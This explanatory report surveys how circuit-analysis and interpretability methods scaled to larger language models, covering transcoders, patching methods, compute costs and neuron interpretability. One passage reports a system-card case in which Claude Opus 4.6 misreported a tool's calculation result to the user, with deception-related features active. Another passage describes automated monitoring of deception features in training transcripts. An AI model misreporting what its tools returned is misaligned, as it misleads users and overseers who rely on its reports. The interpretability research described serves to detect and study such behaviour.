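The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, presents the team's "complete replacement models", the most complete kind of replacement. These add interpretable attention units to the MLP transcoders and show them as separate nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Chinchilla.

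### How far have the tools spread?

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools to other researchers in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools*, the graphs it provided for Google's Gemma model used transcoders from an existing project, GemmaScope. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the open-source library for finding, viewing and testing these graphs. They tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

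Most early cross-layer transcoders for open models were for much smaller ones. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, lists some for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. By 2026, researchers could also download transcoders for larger models. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, lists cross-layer transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B and separate transcoders for each layer of the Gemma-3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Researchers can use these to trace circuits in the larger models, but they still have to study a behaviour to explain it.

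Qwen-3 14B appears to be the largest open model whose feature circuits have been studied in detail. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call their work the largest-scale study of such circuits in open models so far. They compared five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model must first choose "an", so it must already represent the noun in some form.

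Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model's graphs, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is" and promote "an". Performance on the "an" sentences dropped when Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features in cases the models got right, and improved sharply when they multiplied them by five in cases the models got wrong. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. On the "an" sentences they got wrong, far fewer of the relevant features were active.

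This comparison used one task and one family of models over a wide range of sizes, which the studies of attention heads in the previous section mostly did not do. The mechanism was easiest to see in the largest model, because that is where it worked consistently.

Rhyming poems gave a different result. In about half the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the last word of a couplet's second line before writing that line. For instance, when the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, and the model then wrote a line that led to that word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom adapted the rest of the line to it. The models may differ, or the transcoders for Qwen-3 may miss the relevant features.

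Other researchers have adapted the method to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators such as FLUX.1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the original neurons, without a transcoder.

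| Model | Parameters | What researchers did or provided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Graphs from a replacement that includes attention |
| Qwen-3 14B | 14 billion | Study of planning with transcoders |
| Gemma-3 27B | 27 billion | Transcoders available for tracing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Case studies with a cross-layer transcoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | Graphs for selected transcripts |

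The last row shows that Anthropic has kept using the method on its own products, at least up to Claude Opus 4.6. In that model's system card, a report on tests done before its release in February 2026, Anthropic describes a case in which the model misreported the result of a calculation by a software tool. The tool had returned 492, which was wrong, but the model told the user that it had returned 491, the correct answer.

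Features related to deception were active, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model had meant to deceive. They computed an attribution graph, using a relative of the cross-layer transcoder, and found two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's result and promoted 492. The other attended to an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question, and it determined the output. The model therefore seems to have misreported the result because it mixed up two sources, not because it meant to deceive.

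But the deception features were active on the words *after* the answer, and a second model trained to describe activations in plain language also linked them to deception. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 probably recognized the discrepancy after giving the answer. Anthropic describes no intervention test for this case, so the evidence for the graph is weaker than in the Dallas example.

According to the same system card, Anthropic's researchers picked out autoencoder features for concepts they had specified in advance, such as deception and distress, and monitored them automatically on a fraction of the model's training transcripts. They computed attribution graphs only for some transcripts that had already caught their attention.

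## Was the obstacle computing cost, labour or access?

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark at MIT fitted 480 probes to Llama-2-70B, one for each of six datasets at each of its 80 layers. The circuit study of Chinchilla, a model of the same size, had seven authors, took many months and explained part of one skill. Circuit analysis may have needed more computing power than probing, more human work, or better access to the models. Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because we can count operations.

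### Counting forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model on one text, and a probe needs one forward pass per example. Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of world places has 39,585 names. For each name, Llama-2-70B produces 8,192 numbers per layer, and at 16-bit precision each number takes up two bytes. The activations from one layer therefore take up

$$39{,}585 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 650 \text{ megabytes}$$

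A laptop can hold one layer's activations in memory, and all 80 layers come to about 52 gigabytes. Fitting the probe takes very little compute. The largest step in ridge regression, computing the product $A^\top A$, takes about 5 trillion operations. Llama-2-70B performs roughly 140 billion operations per token (two for each parameter), so fitting one probe takes about as much compute as running the model on 40 tokens.

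A brute-force search for a circuit tests every pair of components for a connection. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and these 156 components form $156 \times 155 / 2 = 12{,}090$ pairs. Chinchilla has 5,200 components and about 13.5 million pairs, roughly 1,100 times as many. It also has about 600 times as many parameters, so each forward pass takes about 600 times as much compute. The search therefore takes roughly 670,000 times as much compute in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small.

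DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass. If a multiple-choice question takes 200 tokens, testing every pair of components on 128 questions would use about 8% as much computation as training did. Testing every component singly on the same questions would use about 0.003%. A company that could train Chinchilla could easily run the second search. So the computation required ruled out testing every pair, but it did not rule out patching, which the DeepMind team used.

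### What the pair count leaves out

In some respects 13.5 million is too low. Circuit researchers usually treat a head's query, key and value as separate inputs and count a connection, or edge, into each. This gives about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 3.9 million in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Counted the same way, Chinchilla would have around 40 million. The numbers get much larger if every neuron at every token counts as a component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of these neuron activations in Chinchilla at 2.7 billion for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in *AtP*.

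Testing components in pairs also misses effects that involve larger groups. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Patching the name movers as a group produces an effect of only 0.14, because the backup heads take over. Patching the backups produces 0.74, so ranking by effect size would put the backups first. The paper then repeats the test while holding various later components at their original values, which stops them from compensating. Averaged over many such tests, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Catching every interaction by brute force would require testing every possible set of components, and 156 components form about $10^{47}$ sets.

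In another respect the count is much too high, because nobody searches this way. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output, following only the connections that mattered. Lieberum and colleagues used a calculation that took little compute to narrow Chinchilla's 5,200 components down to 45, then patched those one by one. Searching in a good order avoids most of the work, and researchers can automate the search.

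### Removing edges one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used an algorithm called ACDC to automate the long series of patching experiments in a circuit search. The researcher still chooses the task and the units of analysis.

ACDC starts with the whole model $G$ as its candidate circuit $H$ and works backwards from the output. At each edge $e$, it replaces the activation that passes along the edge with one from a contrasting prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

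$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, and is zero if they are identical. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest increase in divergence the researcher will accept for removing an edge. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

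ACDC is greedy, so it never restores an edge it has removed, and in one case the order in which it visited the edges changed the result. It is also slow. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took more than five hours on GPT-2 small with 200 examples, using one H100, a GPU built for AI. CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges, and each pass takes about 110 times more computation, so the same search would take roughly eight years. That estimate is crude, because a small model leaves much of a GPU idle, but it explains why ACDC was used only on small models. Conmy and colleagues tested it on nothing larger than GPT-2 small.

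### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using gradients. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ the measure of the model's performance. The estimated effect of patching is

$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. These three passes replace 2.7 billion passes, one for each of Chinchilla's neuron activations.

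The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on one of them is $\sigma(7) \approx 0.999$. The slope there is only about 0.0009. If patching lowers the score from 7 to −1, the weight falls by 0.73, but the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.007. The head would look unimportant even though the patch shifts most of its attention to the other token.

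Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either effect can make the method miss them. To find these components, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradients set to zero. The researcher then tests the highest-ranked components by ordinary patching. Kramár and colleagues tried this on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

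These are scores for single components. Researchers can estimate edges in the same way, but the resulting circuits may be poor. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with circuits that kept about 3.4% of the edges:

| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | Not run | 0.92 |
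| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69. The fastest method was almost 900 times faster than ACDC, but both produced circuits with a higher divergence than this.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, treats the search as a training problem. Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives the input

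$$\sum_j \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the contrasting prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the $z_{ji}$ together, so that the predictions stay close to the full model's while most of the values go to zero. The model's weights don't change. Training all the edges together means the method can account for how they interact. Its running time hardly depends on the number of examples.

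With this method, Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating expressions like "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The model has 3,872,820 edges. The circuit for prompts that give instructions kept 1,041 of them, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79.25%. The circuit for prompts that give worked examples kept 1,464, and accuracy fell from 89.25% to 87.25%. Despite these small losses, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model only 90% and 91.25% of the time, respectively.

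Edge Pruning's search for a circuit in CodeLlama-13B ran on 32 H100s, although the model would fit on one. The ordinary model adds each component's output to a single residual stream, but Edge Pruning gives every later component its own mixture of the earlier outputs. It therefore has to keep more than 1,600 vectors per token instead of one.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also learns a number for every edge but replaces unwanted activations with random noise, so it doesn't need contrasting prompts. The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2.2 million edges. The results on that model were comparable to those of gradient methods.

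| Approach | Largest model in these studies | Known loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal (ACDC) | GPT-2 small, 117M | Divergence of 0.92 with 3.4% of edges |
| Attribution patching, single components | Pythia-12B | Misses some important components |
| Edge Pruning | CodeLlama-13B | 2 to 2.75 points; one answer in ten differs |
| IBCircuit | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Comparable to gradient methods |

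By mid-2024, then, searching for a circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model was expensive but possible.

### How strong are the 2026 results on larger models?

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* reports the largest-scale result, a circuit of 347 nodes and 8,923 edges in Llama-70B for adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. The method trains transcoders for the MLP layers, builds a graph of how their features affect one another, groups the features into clusters, and uses a second neural network to select which clusters to search.

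The evidence for this circuit is weak. The abstract gives 91% as the share of behaviour preserved on this task, but the result for Llama-70B is 82%, which falls short of the paper's own standard of more than 90% for a sufficient circuit. The method leaves out attention, which is the only way the model can bring together the two numbers from different tokens. The running time is 28,400 seconds (just under eight hours) in one table and 28.4 hours in another. The paper also credits Edge Pruning to the wrong researchers, and the code is available only on request. These problems don't prove that the circuit is wrong, but it would be rash to count it as the first full circuit at this size until someone reproduces it.

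Other recent results are more careful but also more limited. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. Their method measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% for the same running time. The method also worked on Qwen3-32B, with tens of thousands of components per layer. But it scores components one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit when the components act together.

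Vaidyanathan and colleagues address that problem by learning which sets of components to patch. They start with large sets, where joint effects show up, and gradually shrink them to separate the important components from the rest. The largest model they test is Llama-3.1-8B, and they look only for attention heads.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record the activations of sparse autoencoder features and, instead of patching, use regression to find which earlier features predict later ones. They report experiments on models with up to 9 billion parameters, but on the largest they only select features at one layer, and the circuit they trace from layer to layer is in GPT-2 small. Some of the correlations that regression finds are also spurious. In their circuit, a feature for hunger and thirst feeds into one for words ending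 in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences.

Even in small models, how well a circuit scores depends on the test. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient method on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for the indirect-object task scored a perfect 1.00 when they replaced everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt, but 0.24 when they set everything outside it to zero.

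They also compared six search methods on GPT-2 small. One of them, which tracks how each component's contribution passes through the model, scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same two tests. None of its top 15 components was among the heads Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, and 12 were MLP layers. The search took less than half a minute, compared with almost an hour for ACDC. A fast search can evidently return a circuit that passes the usual tests without showing which mechanism the model uses.

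### Months of manual work

In a summary of the Chinchilla study, Nanda called it a "many month manual slog" and complained of "massive infra pain", meaning trouble with the software and hardware needed to run the experiments. He was a colleague rather than a main contributor, but his account suggests that the methods took a great deal of effort to apply to a model that large. Conmy and colleagues had already described manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models.

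Model size is part of the obstacle. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it has to run on several processors at once. A researcher fitting a probe only has to save the residual stream at chosen points, but patching an attention head requires finding its output within a layer, on whichever processor holds it, and overwriting it before the run continues.

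Automated search does only part of the work, because someone still has to choose the behaviour beforehand and explain the circuit afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues searched all of CodeLlama-13B, but they examined only a small region of the resulting circuits by hand and left a full explanation for future work. More efficient searches have so far mostly produced lists of edges rather than well-explained circuits in large models, which suggests that computation was not the main obstacle.

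Preparing the data for a search also takes time. Most search methods need pairs of prompts that differ only in the respect being studied and have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart. This only requires changing names for the indirect-object task, but it is much harder for an ordinary set of questions and answers. Seth and colleagues say this difficulty has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Their software, CircuitKIT, can create the second prompt automatically, for instance by swapping one person or place for another, and it checks the pairs before the search starts. It also combines thirteen search methods that researchers previously had to collect from separate programs.

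Language models now do some of the labelling. In May 2023, two months before the Chinchilla study appeared, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Labelling already took little human work, but only about 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sparse autoencoder features are often easier to label than neurons. But labelling each feature doesn't explain how hundreds of them work together, and in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues still had to group the features in their attribution graphs by hand.

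By October 2026, AI agents were also running experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used coding agents to carry out the many test runs for their study. Such repetitive work must have taken up much of the Chinchilla team's time. Agents can also write the software for running a large model across many processors.

The remaining human work is harder to measure because published running times usually leave it out. Yin and colleagues, for example, wanted to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. In Gemma-2-9B, their method selected the relevant features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for an older method based on patching. A person then had to read the selected features and decide which were about gender, and the number to read fell only from 71 with the older method to 59 with the new one.

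### The cost of a dictionary

Feature circuits also require researchers to train sparse autoencoders or transcoders first, which takes far more data than training a probe. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for a model with a single layer. For one layer of Llama-2-70B, the same number of activations would take up about 130 terabytes, or 200,000 times as much as the activations for the place names, though researchers can process activations in batches without storing them all.

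The dictionaries themselves are also big. The transcoders in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction* have 65,536 features for each layer of Llama-70B. With an encoder and a decoder vector of 8,192 numbers for each feature, one layer takes

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion parameters}$$

For 80 layers, the total is 86 billion parameters, more than the model has. Cross-layer transcoders need even more parameters per feature, because each feature has a separate output vector for every later layer.

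Google DeepMind reported that training Gemma Scope, its collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, more than 30 million times the 650 megabytes for the place-name probes. Few university groups could pay for computing and storage on this scale.

A dictionary only has to be trained once, however. DeepMind released the autoencoders that Yin and colleagues used in their experiments on Gemma 2. For feature circuits, the computing needed to train dictionaries explains much of why the first results on production models came from Anthropic, and why outside researchers depend on models with published dictionaries. It doesn't explain why circuit analysis lagged in 2023, when most circuit studies treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as components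 and needed no dictionary.

### Who could open a large model?

Both probing and circuit analysis require access to a model's activations. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually return only its text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so outsiders cannot use either method. Google DeepMind carried out the first circuit study of a 70-billion-parameter model on its own model, Chinchilla. It had not released Chinchilla's weights, so nobody outside the company could have done the study or repeated it. The same is true of some early probing, such as Neelakantan and colleagues' work on OpenAI's unreleased GPT models.

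Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month the Chinchilla study appeared. Anyone who accepted the licence and had enough GPUs could then record or change the activations of a strong 70-billion-parameter model. The probes for places, dates and truthfulness appeared three months later, so the release probably determined when the best-known probing papers came out.

Access to weights does much less to explain why circuit analysis lagged behind, since the same weights were available for circuit analysis as for probing and steering. Todd and colleagues patched the attention heads of Llama-2-70B in the same month the probing papers came out. The weights of two other large models, BLOOM and OPT-66B, had been available since 2022, before Llama 2 was released.

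The available tools may have favoured probes a little more. Standard software for running language models can return the residual stream at every layer, which is all that most probes need. Circuit analysis needs the output of each head and a way to change it during the run. Seth and colleagues name two tools that provide this, TransformerLens and NNsight. Both let a researcher attach a function that reads or overwrites a component's activation. TransformerLens now works with more than two hundred kinds of model. NDIF, a service connected with NNsight, runs large models on shared servers, so researchers can experiment on them without owning the GPUs.

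Better tools have not automatically led to work on larger models. CircuitKIT is built on TransformerLens and can load models with many billions of parameters, but the largest model its developers used to compare model families has 2.8 billion.

### Small models by choice

Many researchers did not want a larger model. After the Chinchilla study, Nanda was "mildly more optimistic" that work on small models was fine, and thought it "extremely worth it for the much faster feedback loops". If one test takes ten minutes on GPT-2 small, a test that needs 600 times the computation takes about four days on the same hardware. A researcher who has to test and revise a guess about what a head does dozens of times can finish within a week on GPT-2 small, but would need months on the larger model.

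This was his personal view, but his team had just made the methods work at 70 billion parameters, so he probably wasn't recommending small models out of necessity. Researchers have much less reason to use small models for probing, because once they have saved the activations, they can fit a new probe in seconds or minutes, whatever the size of the model.

Small models also have known circuits against which researchers can check a new method's results. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had already worked out by hand, all of them in GPT-2 small or even smaller transformers. Bian and colleagues chose GPT-2 and two familiar tasks to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. Yin and colleagues used a collection of small transformers with known circuits built into them. This reliance on small models tends to perpetuate itself, because each new search method needs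 to be tested on a known circuit, and the known circuits are in small models.

Sometimes the research question determines the choice of model. Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether the frequency of a word in the training data affects the circuit that copies it. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters because the training text and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, are public. This let them count how often each token occurs. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Llama 2, because Meta released the weights without the training data. All but the smallest Pythia model copied the right token at least 92.9% of the time, so a larger model would have added little.

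Researchers can use a small model only if it can do the task they want to study. In 2023, this was a good reason to study multiple-choice questions in the largest Chinchilla model. By 2026, Wong and colleagues could use open models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

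## Was the obstacle the lack of a usable unit of analysis?

From about 2022 to 2025, many researchers blamed the slow progress of circuit analysis on neurons, which seemed to mix too many meanings for anyone to understand a circuit made of them. On this view, tracing circuits through a model's MLP layers required better units, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders to supply them. In 2026, several studies reported that the neurons of recent models are readable enough to use directly. If so, researchers may have spent years waiting for tools they didn't strictly need.

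### Why mixed neurons trouble circuits more than probes

Imagine a layer with three neurons, each of which responds to two kinds of thing:

$$n_1 = \text{cat} + \text{car}, \qquad n_2 = \text{car} + \text{dog}, \qquad n_3 = \text{cat} + \text{dog}$$

None of these neurons has a single meaning. But $\tfrac12(n_1 + n_2 - n_3)$ equals "car" exactly, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples of cars will find those weights. Steering works too. Adding 1 to both $n_1$ and $n_2$ has the same effect as a little more car in the input. The researcher has named the concept in advance, so any direction that tracks it will do, and it doesn't matter what neuron 1 means by itself. (The best direction for reading, with weights ½, ½ and −½, also differs from the best one for steering, with weights 1, 1 and 0. Marks and Tegmark found a similar mismatch for truth.)

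Suppose neuron 1 strongly excites a neuron in the next layer. A circuit analyst can't tell from this connection whether the second neuron depends on cats or on cars, and the uncertainty grows with every further step. The analyst also has no list of concepts to look for. A trained dictionary of features is meant to provide both that list and the direction for each concept.

This argument explains why circuit researchers did not analyze the insides of MLP layers. It explains less well why they stayed with small models, because GPT-2 small has mixed neurons too. Wang and colleagues treated its MLP layers as whole blocks, as Lieberum and colleagues did with Chinchilla's, and both teams built their circuits mainly from attention heads.

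### The evidence for mixing

The most famous mixed neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in the same network in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing information about the car in unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it.

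Neurons looked less interpretable in language models. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a rater scored neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) supplied a reason for the mixing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, credit it with the first concrete demonstration of superposition in trained networks. A simplified case shows why training can favour it. Suppose a network has to pass two features through a single number. Each feature is present (1) with probability $p$, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). If the network stores only the first feature and always guesses the average for the second, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. It could instead store the difference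 $x_1 - x_2$, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. That fails only when both are present and cancel out, for an expected error of $2p^2$. Sharing the number is therefore better whenever

$$2p^2 < p(1-p), \quad \text{that is, } p < \tfrac13$$

If each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing makes the error about 50 times smaller. The toy networks learned arrangements of this kind and packed more features together as the features became rarer.

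However, the shared number in this example is a narrow channel that information passes through unchanged, so it is more like the residual stream than a neuron. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that real transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much noise, and partly because the residual stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, while each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons. This argument is mostly about what to expect, but it shows that good evidence for superposition somewhere in a model is not by itself evidence that its neurons are mixed.

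### Measuring neurons in the right place

Arora and colleagues tested neurons as units for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP layer in this model computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x), \qquad m = W_d\, h$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The entries of $h$ are the neurons. The output projection matrix $W_d$ mixes them into the vector $m$, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

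Earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features used the entries of $m$. Arora and colleagues used those of $h$, and could preserve the same behaviour with circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which encourages single entries to become meaningful during training. Nothing singles out the entries of $m$ in this way, since one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, changing every entry of $m$ without changing the model's behaviour.

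So some of the evidence against neurons had come from measuring something else.

### A better attribution rule

With this change, neurons still did slightly worse than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's importance.

The older method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from $v'$, its value on a contrasting sentence, to $v$, its value on the original one. It averages the gradient of the performance measure $F$ over the steps:

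$$\hat{I} = (v - v')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

With $n = 10$, this takes ten backward passes. The new method, called RelP, takes one. It calculates the gradient in a linearised copy of the model, $F_{\text{lin}}$:

$$\hat{I} = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial F_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}$$

The copy freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values on the given prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues do for attribution graphs. They also replace the MLP layers with a transcoder, whereas RelP keeps the original neurons and linearises them with two further rules, so it doesn't require training a dictionary.

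One RelP rule handles SiLU, defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. This function reaches its minimum, about −0.28, at $x \approx -1.28$, where its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would therefore attribute none of that output to the input. RelP treats $\sigma(x) \approx 0.22$ as a constant, so the slope becomes 0.22 and the full −0.28 is attributed to the input.

The other rule covers the multiplication of two vectors in the formula for $h$. For a product $ab$, the usual method of multiplying activation by gradient credits $a$ with $ab$ and $b$ with $ab$, which adds up to twice the actual output. RelP halves both credits. With these rules, the scores at each layer add up to the same total.

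Linearising affects only the backward pass that produces the scores. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so a bad approximation would have produced circuits that performed badly there. The method freezes the attention patterns, so, like attribution graphs, it can't explain them.

### How small were the circuits?

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Harder versions put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured faithfulness as

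$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F$ is the average difference between the logits of the two verb forms, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all neurons set to their averages.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron twice if it matters at two tokens. Setting only those 200 to their averages did about as much damage as setting every neuron to its average. Results were broadly similar for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The method also worked when the search used no contrasting sentences.

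The connections between the neurons are harder to narrow down. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many for a person to look through, unlike a set of 200 neurons.

### Dallas and Austin without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues then repeated the state-capital example that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These neurons fell into the same kinds of groups as in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

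When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing each of the other groups also changed the model's top answer as expected, except for the group that responds to the word "state". The researchers chose the strength of intervention for each group from a wide range, so the test was somewhat generous.

In most of 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

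Some of the 23 neurons fit their groups only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The selection also relied on descriptions that a language model had written earlier for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Their method avoids training a dictionary and the errors a dictionary introduces, but they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

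### Were the early examples misread?

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since rejected the usual reading of both InceptionV1 examples. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that no later neuron uses the combination in which a car seemed to be represented among dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing anything there.

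The stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements. With the same size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as cars of many kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, those neurons should instead have been the most likely to combine unrelated things.

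For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Results were similar in much larger models such as Kimi K3. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". This could be counted as one job that developed over time or as a response to three different inputs.

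Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, address this problem by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

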